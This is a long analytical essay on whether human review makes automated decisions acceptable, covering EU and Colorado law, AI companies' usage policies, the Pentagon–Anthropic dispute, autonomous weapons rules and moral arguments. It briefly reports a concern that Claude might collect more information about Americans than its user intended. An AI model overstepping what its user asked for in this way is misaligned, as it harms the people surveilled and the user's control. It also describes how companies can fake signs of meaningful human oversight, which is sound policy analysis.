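The exemptions in Article 6(3) remove a system from the high-risk tier, and Article 5 contains no similar exemptions. An employer might also cite Article 6(3) and argue that its emotion software only performs a preparatory task for the manager. But according to paragraph 126 of the draft, if a system meets all the conditions of a ban, there is no need to ask whether it is high-risk.

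A system that is successfully argued to fall outside a ban is usually still subject to the high-risk rules. For example, emotion recognition at work is not banned when it is used for a real safety reason, but the European Commission classifies it as high-risk. From December 2027, the law will therefore generally require the human oversight that an employer may have offered as a reason not to be regulated.

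### Who takes the blame

Nominal review can also harm the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

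In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

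Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always works, a task people are known to do badly. The call centre's manager, with her two hundred alerts a day, would have an even better excuse.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by keeping liability with the companies. In discrimination cases, Colorado's new law divides fault between the software developer and the company that uses the software, according to what each did. It also generally voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor therefore cannot escape its share of the liability through a contract term requiring the customer's staff to check every result. But the law does not stop an employer from disciplining the recruiter who approved the result.

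Critics use the word "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for advertising a person's involvement to make an automated process seem more acceptable than it is. (Some researchers instead use it for making robots look human to mislead the public.) A humanwashing claim can be literally true. An employer whose recruiter glances at each rejection before confirming it can truthfully say "We never rely solely on AI", but an applicant would probably imagine a more careful review.

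### Signs of nominal review, and how to fake the opposite

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review requires more than most legal tests do. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output and its limits. She must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and "not default to the system output". An inspector cannot directly observe whether a reviewer defaults to the output, and has to rely on signs that a company can manipulate.

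The most familiar sign of real review is how often reviewers overrule the software, but this rate means little unless one knows how often the software is wrong. A company can raise the rate by setting a quota or by giving reviewers recommendations that nobody could approve. If it adds 50 absurd recommendations to 950 ordinary ones and the reviewer rejects only the absurd ones, she will have overruled 5% of the total without correcting a single real mistake. An inspector should therefore read a sample of both the overruled and the approved cases.

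Very short review times are strong evidence of nominal review, but long ones are weaker evidence of real review. A reviewer can open 20 files at once, do something else for 15 minutes and then approve them all. The log will show 15 minutes for each file, or five hours in total. Comparing that total with her paid hours would expose the trick, though it would not show whether she was concentrating.

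Access to other evidence is harder to fake, but a company can attach a complete file to every case knowing that nobody will read it. It can also supply a second AI summary, which may repeat the first system's error. Written reasons that mentioned facts the software had not given the reviewer used to be a better sign of real review. Now that a language model can write such reasons in seconds, an inspector would learn more by asking the reviewer to explain a few recent decisions in person.

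The last sign of nominal review is how an organisation treats reviewers who disagree with the software. A policy that promises to protect them is easy to write, so it is more useful to look at how the work is organised. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a form and a supervisor's signature, a tired reviewer will tend to agree. Bonuses based on the number of cases completed have the same effect. An employer can hide this imbalance by demanding written reasons for both answers but providing ready-made text for only one. Former reviewers are often the best witnesses, and the reporting on Cigna's 1.2-second refusals relied on internal records and a former company doctor. Legal protection for such witnesses may do more to expose nominal review than another reporting duty.

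All these signs become less reliable once companies know that a regulator uses them. *Null Compliance* cites the general finding that measurements lose value when decisions depend on them, especially near a threshold. Test cases with known errors are harder to manipulate if the regulator chooses them and the company does not know which they are.

### Should good review earn an exemption?

Companies can object that they have less reason to pay for human review if it never changes how the law treats them. An employer with careful recruiters would face the same audits and paperwork as one whose recruiters approve every AI recommendation.

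Suppose complying with a hiring law costs an employer $30,000 a year. Nominal review costs $5,000 and prevents no mistakes, while careful review costs $60,000. If using any human reviewer exempts the employer from the law, it saves $25,000 by choosing nominal review over compliance. It will choose careful review only if that prevents mistakes that would cost it more than the extra $55,000. Without the exemption, the employer must comply either way, and careful review is worthwhile if it prevents mistakes that would cost more than $60,000. Abolishing the exemption therefore removes the reason for nominal review and only slightly weakens the reason for careful review.

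The objection is much stronger if the authority can tell careful review from careless review. If only careful review earned the exemption, the employer would choose it over complying with the law whenever it prevented mistakes worth more than the extra $30,000 it cost. These costs are invented, but any credit for review encourages good review only to the extent that somebody verifies its quality. New York gave the credit without checking how good the review was.

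Another problem with the objection is that the law can require review. The AI Act will do so for high-risk systems, and Colorado requires it when someone asks for it after an adverse decision. Careful reviewers also reduce the risk of discrimination claims. Where neither a legal duty nor liability applies, a regulator could offer less frequent audits to companies whose reviewers catch a high share of planted errors. A company would lose this benefit if its reviewers stopped paying attention.

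There is no reason to offer such a reward when a practice is banned. A call centre that stopped paying its manager to check anger alerts would do no harm if it also switched off the software.

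## How do AI companies' usage policies and military rules treat human review?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies each prohibit some uses of their models, even with human review. They allow others, such as hiring and lending, only if a person reviews the output. Military rules on autonomous weapons mostly restrict what people may delegate to a machine, and the American rule requires less of the person than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

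A usage policy is a contract term, so a customer who breaks it risks losing access to the model, not a fine from a regulator. Losing access can still be a serious penalty for a company whose product depends on the model.

### Two groups of uses in each policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using its AI model, Claude, to build or support systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban is broader than the AI Act's, which covers only emotions inferred from faces or voices in workplaces and schools. The call centre's employer therefore could not build its anger detector on Claude, even to measure customers' anger.

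The same policy lets the employer use Claude to evaluate an agent's performance, but a qualified person "must meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, a licence where the law requires one, and authority to change the result. The employer must also tell the agent that it used AI. The manager's review therefore makes it acceptable for Claude to assess sales figures, but not to rate anger.

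OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, list several purposes for which customers may "never" use its services. Much of the list resembles Article 5 of the AI Act, including the ban on inferring emotions at work. A separate rule forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The policies don't define human review, so a customer could try to satisfy this rule with a reviewer who only clicks a button to approve each action.

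| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions | Forbidden, except for medical or safety reasons | Forbidden at work and in education, with the same exceptions |
| Scoring people's social behaviour | Forbidden without notification or consent | Forbidden |
| Live face recognition in public places | Forbidden without the person's consent | Forbidden |
| Deciding whom to arrest or charge | Forbidden, even as a suggestion | Needs OpenAI's approval and human review |
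| Developing weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden unless OpenAI approves an exception |
| Hiring, credit and housing decisions | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure | Allowed with human review |
| Paying an insurance claim in full | Allowed without review | Seems to need human review |

The border between OpenAI's two groups is sometimes unclear. Its "never" list includes classifying individuals by their "personal traits", but employment is one of the areas where human review is enough. A program that ranks job applicants by how conscientious they seem could fall into either group. If it falls under the "never" list, OpenAI prohibits it even if a recruiter reviews the rankings.

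### What can lift a company's ban

Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" in law enforcement and criminal justice, such as whom to investigate, arrest or release early. Anthropic also states explicitly that review by a qualified person does not make these suggestions acceptable, although it does for some other uses.

Because the policy includes the word "suggest", it applies even when a detective makes the final decision herself. If it only forbade using AI to make these decisions, she could say that she had made them. The parole tool that the European Commission considers lawful, because it only supports a human assessment, would break this rule.

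Consent, a medical or safety reason, or the company's own permission can lift some of the bans. OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions for approved uses. Anthropic may agree to different limits with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. A company's permission resembles the judge's authorisation for live face recognition, because it comes before the use and can take account of people a later reviewer would never see. Unlike a judge, however, an AI company may gain a large contract by agreeing.

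Anthropic does not require human review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as granting a public benefit. If an insurer uses Claude to assess 10,000 claims and pays 9,000 in full, a qualified person must review only the other 1,000, including any paid in part. This rule directs reviewers to the cases where a mistake hurts the customer, as California's law on medical necessity largely does.

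The policy also exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation, which leaves a gap like the one in Colorado's law.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute over two limits in the company's terms. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But they had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude.

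In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

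The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use Anthropic had excluded. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. But the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any limits. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, Parnell said, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic replied that it leaves operational decisions to the military, and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use. The dispute was therefore mainly about who sets the limits and whether existing law is sufficient.

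Two courts have since ruled differently on the designations, which were made under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the court found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk and had acted over a contract term it considered essential.

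That label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The courts have been deciding whether the government could penalise Anthropic, so their rulings don't settle whether either use is acceptable.

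### Why a person answers one objection better than the other

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and attacking targets. He argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for such weapons and lacks the critical judgement of trained troops. He called partly autonomous weapons vital and said that even fully autonomous ones might one day be needed.

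If an officer chooses each target and has the time and information to reject the software's proposals, the weapon is no longer fully autonomous, and the officer supplies the judgement that Amodei says fully autonomous weapons lack. Anthropic's limit therefore bans delegating the choice of targets to software.

Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance mainly because he considers it incompatible with democratic values. The American government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can automatically assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale.

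Suppose an agency's software compiles such profiles of 200 million people and flags 10,000 as suspicious. Analysts read every flagged profile carefully and correctly dismiss 9,900. This spares those people a wrongful investigation, but the agency still holds all 200 million profiles. The review also doesn't help someone whose profile is never opened but who stays away from a protest because the agency might record her attendance.

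The analysts also don't restore the limit that manual labour once set on how many people an agency could profile. If compiling one profile by hand took ten hours, compiling 200 million would take two billion hours, or a year's work for about a million people, which no agency could have managed. With AI, an agency needs only enough analysts to read the 10,000 profiles that the software picks out.

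Human review can still help here. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and a good supervisor could catch some of that. A person could do more by deciding earlier. If a judge had to approve each profile before the software compiled it, the agency might hold a few thousand profiles of suspects, which would be hard to call mass surveillance. But the judge would then be restricting the practice itself, which an analyst reading the results does not do.

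### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language OpenAI published allows use for "all lawful purposes", and its restrictions are narrower than the red lines.

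The contract bars the military from using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". The clause therefore bans delegating control to the AI only where another rule already requires human control.

The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, an article in Transformer, called the company's claims about surveillance misleading at best. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording, under which the military may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This expressly includes surveillance using personal data bought from commercial sources, which was Amodei's main example. The new clause is close to a ban on the practice, since no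 reviewer can lift it. The word "intentionally" weakens it, because an agency could describe what it learns about Americans as a by-product of foreign intelligence.

OpenAI argues that its technical safeguards make these terms stronger than Anthropic's. It says that it runs its own safety software and that its models run only in the cloud, whereas fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. The cloud argument is good for a drone that has to work without a connection, but weaker for software at a headquarters that picks targets and sends the coordinates to a pilot.

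OpenAI also promises that its own security-cleared staff will be "in the loop", with engineers helping the government and researchers helping to improve the systems. The announcement doesn't say that these staff approve individual outputs or see each use, so they seem closer to monitors than to the officer who must approve a target.

It is not entirely certain which version of the contract the parties signed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version, released after a freedom of information lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this version was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

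OpenAI has since published principles for national security work, which it also applies to its existing work with the Pentagon. They require human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and OpenAI acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. But people need not decide on every action the system takes. It can be enough for them to make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. This looks more permissive than the February red line on autonomous weapons and closely resembles the military's rule.

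### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, last updated in January 2023 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It distinguishes weapons by what the operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This is the human in the loop.
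- With a human-supervised weapon, the operator can watch and stop an attack. Soldiers call this a human *on* the loop.
- A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

The directive does not ban the last of these, but it sets out an approval process for them and requires the design of every weapon to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that someone must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and must judge that doing so complies with the law of war. The weapon may then operate without a human in the loop.

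Suppose a commander knows that a valley contains enemy tanks and no civilians. She launches a drone that will search the valley for two hours and attack any tank it recognises. She may have exercised enough judgement to satisfy the directive, even though nobody approves each attack. If no other rule requires human control in that situation, OpenAI's contract clause would not prohibit its model from directing the drone.

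One argument for placing the human decision so early is that the commander had time to study the valley, while an operator who has five seconds to approve each target may add little. But the commander can't respond to what happens later. If a family drives into the valley after an hour, only the drone's ability to tell their car from a tank protects them, unless someone is also watching.

The directive is a policy, so the department can change it without a new law. Congress requires only that the secretary notify its defence committees of a change within 30 days and explain it. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, and that a later change would therefore not loosen the contract's limits.

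### Weapons the Red Cross would ban even under supervision

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants stricter rules. In *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), it asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also asked them to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, as opposed to objects such as tanks. The ICRC would allow the rest with effective human supervision and limits on targets, place, duration and situation.

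The ICRC's proposal would ban a sentry gun that detects and shoots people by itself, even if a soldier watches the screen, ready to press a stop button. Directive 3000.09 could allow the same gun. The ICRC's ban wouldn't cover the gun if it fired only at individuals the soldier had really chosen, because the committee defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

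No treaty contains these bans. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to begin work on international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text. The governments left open whether it will be binding, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The agreement does not yet prohibit any weapon or require any particular form of human control.

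### Twenty seconds per target

Rules that focus on autonomous weapons may not cover software that only proposes targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used such a system, called Lavender, in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely residents were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

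According to these sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They did not have to examine the intelligence behind the rating. One officer said he had added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval. The sources also said the army knew from checking a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

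If that error rate applied to all 37,000 people, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. Checking a target's sex would expose a mistake only if the software had marked a woman, not if it had marked a male civilian or a man with the same name as a militant.

The army rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules.

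Both accounts could be partly true, since the army described what its procedures require and the officers gave their account of what they did. Logs of the analysts' work would be better evidence than either. According to Fox News, the US military has similarly said that humans make the final decisions when it uses AI tools in the Iran conflict. That assurance also does not specify how much time and information those people have.

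Even on the officers' account, a person authorised each strike, so there was a human in the loop in the directive's terms, and Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. A ban on fully autonomous weapons, including the limit Anthropic fought to keep, would not have covered it. To cover a case like this, a rule has to specify what the person must know and check before approving a target.

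## Does human review change what is morally wrong with a practice?

Human review removes a moral wrong only if the reviewer changes what makes the practice wrong. She can give someone the personal consideration that software can't, and sometimes decide on fairer grounds than the software did, but she can't undo an intrusion that happened before her review. A manager who reads her staff's moods without any software is the most awkward case for this view, because no ban on AI applies to her.

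### The argument and its missing premise

The moral argument against the human-in-the-loop defence has two premises:

1. The practice is wrong because it has a certain feature.
2. The practice still has that feature when a person reviews the output.

The conclusion that review does not remove the wrong doesn't quite follow. Walking into a stranger's house is wrong because it is his home, but if he invites you in, you may enter even though it is still his home. The argument therefore needs a third premise, that review adds nothing that cancels or outweighs the wrong. In the call centre, an agent's free consent might cancel the wrong of reading her emotions, but her manager can't consent for her.

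People also often don't say which feature of a practice they object to. Someone who calls the anger detector "creepy" may dislike the constant scoring, the mistakes, or the thought that nobody will listen to her side. A reviewer can correct some of the mistakes and perhaps listen to her side.

Under American law, a reviewer who produces good results has not necessarily fixed everything wrong with a government practice. Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that courts can strike down an official act because of how the state behaved, even if the state could have done the same thing properly. For example, an official who refuses a permit because of the applicant's religion acts unlawfully even if the applicant had also missed the deadline.

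### Intrusion, unfair treatment and disrespect

In the call centre, the employer's system intrudes on an agent by extracting information about her feelings that she did not choose to give. This happens before the manager opens the clip, so the manager's review does not undo the intrusion.

If software can't intrude on anyone because nobody learns anything until a person looks, then the manager's review causes the intrusion, since she is the first person to learn what the software inferred. It is also a weak defense to compare the software to a cat, which can watch someone undress without invading her privacy. A cat doesn't keep records for an employer, and nobody has to control her face all day because of one.

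Human review can do more about unfair treatment. Suppose a welfare office gives a claimant a higher fraud score because his wife is foreign. If a caseworker ignores the score and checks his declared income against his payslips, her decision doesn't depend on his wife's nationality. But he has still been treated unfairly if she opened his file rather than his neighbour's because of the score.

It is less obvious that judging people by statistics about others is always unfair. Huq uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. If the screen is another colour, the owner is merely unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Her evidence, unlike his, depends on the screen's actual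 colour at the time.

Huq sees no general objection to using group statistics for predictions, but thinks the difference between statistics and evidence about the individual may matter when the state blames someone for a past act. If an office punished claimants for belonging to a group with a high fraud rate, being honest would not protect a member of that group. A caseworker who reads the claimant's payslips helps by adding evidence about him in particular, but one who sees only the score has no more of that evidence than the software.

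The complaint of disrespect is that no human decided the person's fate, so a reviewer who really considers the case removes the wrong. The argument's second premise is then false, and the human-in-the-loop defence works. A ban on delegation makes most sense as a response to this kind of wrong. People still dispute whether being judged by software is disrespectful at all.

### When review prevents enough harm

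A defender can concede that an intrusion remains and still argue that review makes the practice acceptable overall. For example, a crisis helpline might use software that monitors calls for suicidal distress and sends an ambulance to callers flagged as in danger. Suppose it raises 1,000 alerts a month, of which 100 are genuine. Without a reviewer, 900 people get an ambulance they did not need, and some may never dare to call again. A nurse who listens to each flagged call cancels 800 of the false alarms and none of the genuine ones. Many people would accept the software only if the nurse reviewed its alerts.

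The objection succeeds in this case. The software still analyzes every caller's voice for signs of distress, but saving lives justifies this, and the nurse limits the harm to callers. The helpline still owes callers something for the intrusion, such as telling them about the software and deleting the scores.

The call centre's employer can't use this argument as easily, because the main harm its manager prevents is one that its own software creates. If the software raises 80 false alerts a day and she discards 60, she keeps 60 false entries out of agents' files, but without the software there would be no false alerts. The employer should therefore compare the reviewed system with having no system. The benefit is then whatever improvement in appraisals comes from knowing when agents are angry, which is a much weaker reason to use the system than saving lives.

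An organisation also cannot assume that adding a person prevents harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the people, combining them lowered performance.

Some moral traditions also hold that certain wrongs can't be outweighed. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane, because the law treated the people on board as objects. Saving lives on the ground did not justify treating them this way. A minister would have given the order, but that human decision did not protect the passengers' dignity.

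### Can a person restore respect?

*The right to a human in the loop* (Meg Leta Jones, 2017) traces a long disagreement between Europe and the United States about whether automation is disrespectful. European data protection law gives people a right to a human in the loop to protect their dignity, while American law has encouraged full automation on the view that computers are fair and objective. If a European feels insulted by the same automated refusal that an American finds reassuringly impartial, the insult may depend partly on what people are used to.

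Huq doubts that human decision-makers treat people with more respect than machines do, especially in welfare offices and criminal courts that handle cases in bulk. An official may rank someone in a hurry, discuss her failings in front of strangers, or dislike her, whereas a machine has no contempt to show. Huq suspects that the wish for a human judge may be a matter of taste, and that what seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to the next generation.

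The best-known case on the other side is Catherine Taylor's. She was an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Huq cites the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who reports that the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. It seems obvious that Taylor should have had a right to have someone do that.

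Huq answers that giving Catherine Taylor a right to human review also gives it to "Elizabeth Taylors", his name for people whom the software correctly refused and who appeal anyway. Reviewers can't always tell the two apart, and people with money and education are more likely to appeal. If 100 Catherines and 300 Elizabeths appeal, and the reviewer accepts 70% of the Catherines and 30% of the Elizabeths, she corrects 70 errors and makes 90 new ones. These figures are invented, but Huq also gives real examples of human discretion making things worse. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and by some accounts so did racial disparities.

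He concludes that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one. Such a decision would meet standards of due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses the idea and describes it as a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

Counting errors doesn't settle the matter, however. Someone wrongly refused a home loses much more than the state loses by housing someone who narrowly fails to qualify, so 70 corrections might justify 90 new mistakes. Huq would reply that in a housing queue, an undeserving applicant takes a needy one's place. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object more broadly to the argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. In their view, deciding about human beings involves special emotional and moral considerations.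 Huq partly agrees, since he would keep machines away from decisions that require moral judgement, so the remaining disagreement is about how many decisions require it.

A right may also have more than one justification. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision might be justified in the same way even if none of the principles Huq examines is enough by itself.

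But even its supporters should want more than someone checking a screen. Catherine Taylor needed someone to look into her side of the story. The call centre's manager can review every clip about an agent without speaking to him, and the agent may reasonably feel that nobody has listened. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and concludes that the right has failed on all counts, including dignity. He wants the law to protect people's agency through other means as well as, or instead of, humans in the loop. For a worker, that might mean a say in whether the employer installs the software.

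Huq's alternative doesn't help with intrusion either. If the call centre's anger detector became perfectly calibrated, it would reveal agents' feelings more reliably and intrude on their privacy more.

### Can a person restore accountability?

The most careful criticism of this idea comes from the legal and moral debate about weapons. Eggert argues in *Rethinking ‘Meaningful Human Control’* that human control does less than its supporters assume to make weapons comply with the right rules, protect dignity, or establish who is responsible. Wilson and colleagues recognise the same three problems in health care and finance.

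Eggert points out that a person can ensure a system follows the rules and still do wrong, because the rules may permit too much. On dignity, supporters of human control say that only a person understands what it means to take a life. Eggert replies that a sadist understands this very well and may enjoy killing for that reason. The office equivalent is a manager who knows exactly how much an anger alert will hurt an agent she dislikes.

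On responsibility, she distinguishes punishment, which requires someone to blame, from compensation, which doesn't. For example, a state can pay reparations for an injustice whose perpetrators are long dead. A bank could therefore compensate everyone its software wrongly refused without finding an employee to blame. People who acted earlier can also be responsible. Nathan Wood, also writing about weapons, argues that limits set in advance can keep it clear who is responsible even if no one supervises the system live.

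An organisation can be accountable without a human reviewer by naming the director who bought the software, publishing its reasons for using it and compensating people harmed by mistakes. A reviewer adds to that accountability if she can explain an individual decision, which the director usually can't.

### The manager who needs no software

A manager who walks past an agent's desk and thinks "he looks furious" breaks no ban on AI, even if she mentions it in his appraisal. An employer using the banned anger detector could hand its work to her one step at a time. She would first confirm the alerts, then choose which clips to watch, and finally do everything without the software. The employer would then be outside the ban. This seems to imply that enough human involvement makes the practice lawful at some point, and an employer with a diligent manager may claim to have reached that point.

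The problem with this argument is that human involvement can increase in two ways. The manager can take over the software's task, or she can do something extra after the software has finished, such as checking its result. The last stage of the story is lawful because the software no longer infers anyone's emotions, which is what the ban forbids. If she only adds a check, the software still infers them. Similarly, a cyclist with a hidden motor can comply with the rules of a race by removing the motor, but not by leaving it running and pedalling harder, even if his legs do 90% of the work.

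*Humans in the Loop*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, describes the related mistake of adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. It calls this "the MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine working together have problems of their own, so one can't assume that the machine's role matters less and less as the person's role grows.

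That answers the legal objection, but the employer can still ask why it is morally wrong for software to do what a manager does every day. One reason is scale. If the software reads the faces of 50 agents once a second through an eight-hour shift, it makes 1.44 million readings a day. A manager who glances at each agent 20 times a day makes 1,000 and forgets most of them. An agent can also see the manager looking and explain his expression, perhaps by telling her that his mother is ill or that his face normally looks that way.

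These reasons also apply to practices that don't use AI, which is uncomfortable for supporters of the ban. An employer could reproduce much of the wrong by paying supervisors to watch camera feeds all day and grade every face in a spreadsheet. No ban on AI would apply, though data protection law might. The agents would have nearly the same complaint. The objection is therefore right that AI is not what makes reading people's moods wrong. AI makes it cheap enough to do to everyone all the time, which is a good reason for a law to target AI. But none of this makes the anger detector acceptable when a manager checks it.

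### Where replacing and adding are hard to tell apart

The distinction is less clear when the software does part of the inferring. According to the AI Act's preamble, detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a raised voice, does not count as emotion recognition unless it is used to identify or infer emotions. Suppose the software reports that an agent frowned 14 times and raised his voice twice, and the manager concludes that he was angry. The manager seems to have made the prohibited inference herself. But the preamble doesn't specify who has to do the inferring, and her employer installed the software so that someone would infer emotions from its reports. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether this use is prohibited.

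Another design shows the manager ten clips a day marked "worth watching", without mentioning emotion. If the developers trained the software on clips that earlier managers had labelled angry, it still selects clips for anger, even though it doesn't display the word. If it instead selects calls that lasted more than half an hour, it infers nothing about anyone's feelings, and the manager makes her own judgement about what she sees in the agent's face.

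An employer can find out which of these it has by switching the software off for a week. If the manager no longer knows whose face to look at, she was relying on the software's output. If she carries on as before, she has made the software unnecessary, but she has replaced it only if the employer leaves it off.

Human review can gradually reduce unfair treatment and disrespect. As a caseworker gives a fraud score less weight, the caseworker treats claimants more on their own merits, and at some point the score hardly matters. Nobody can say exactly where that point is, as with many moral distinctions. In these cases the employer's argument that enough human involvement makes a difference is sound, as long as the involvement reduces the software's contribution to the decision.

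### Three imaginary reviewers

Real reviewers differ in many ways at once, so imagining extreme ones helps to separate a reviewer's effect on the outcome from anything else she might contribute.

| Reviewer | Intrusion | Unfair treatment | Disrespect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never disagrees with the software | Remains | Remains | Removed only if she really considers each case |
| Never makes a mistake | Remains, and the results reveal more | Removed only if she also rejects unfair criteria | Removed, if people can put their side to her |
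| Decides before seeing the score | Remains | Removed, unless the score selects the cases or changes her mind | Removed |

Two officials each approve all 1,000 of the software's recommendations. One reads every file and would have made the same decisions without the software, while the other signs without reading. Neither prevents any harm, so people who value review only for catching errors should regard both officials as a waste of money. If the first official's claimants were treated better, it can only be because somebody considered their cases. People who think this matters have a reason to value review that has nothing to do with catching errors.

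Nevada has planned something close to this for disputed unemployment benefits, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). An AI tool analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends a ruling, which a human referee signs if he agrees. The aim is to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Much of the three hours may have gone into writing, so five minutes might be enough for a referee who remembers the hearing well. But if he disagrees, he has to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. This could expose faults in the tool, but it could also make a busy referee more likely to agree with it.

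If a caseworker's only task is to predict fraud, and a spouse's nationality helps to predict it, she can do the task perfectly and still treat people unfairly. If she is also a perfect moral judge, she will refuse to count nationality and will often have to ignore the software's score. The software is then of little use to her except to save time. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green and Kak, 2021) describes a similar paradox in real policies, which ask people to oversee algorithms that were supposed to make up for human deficiencies.

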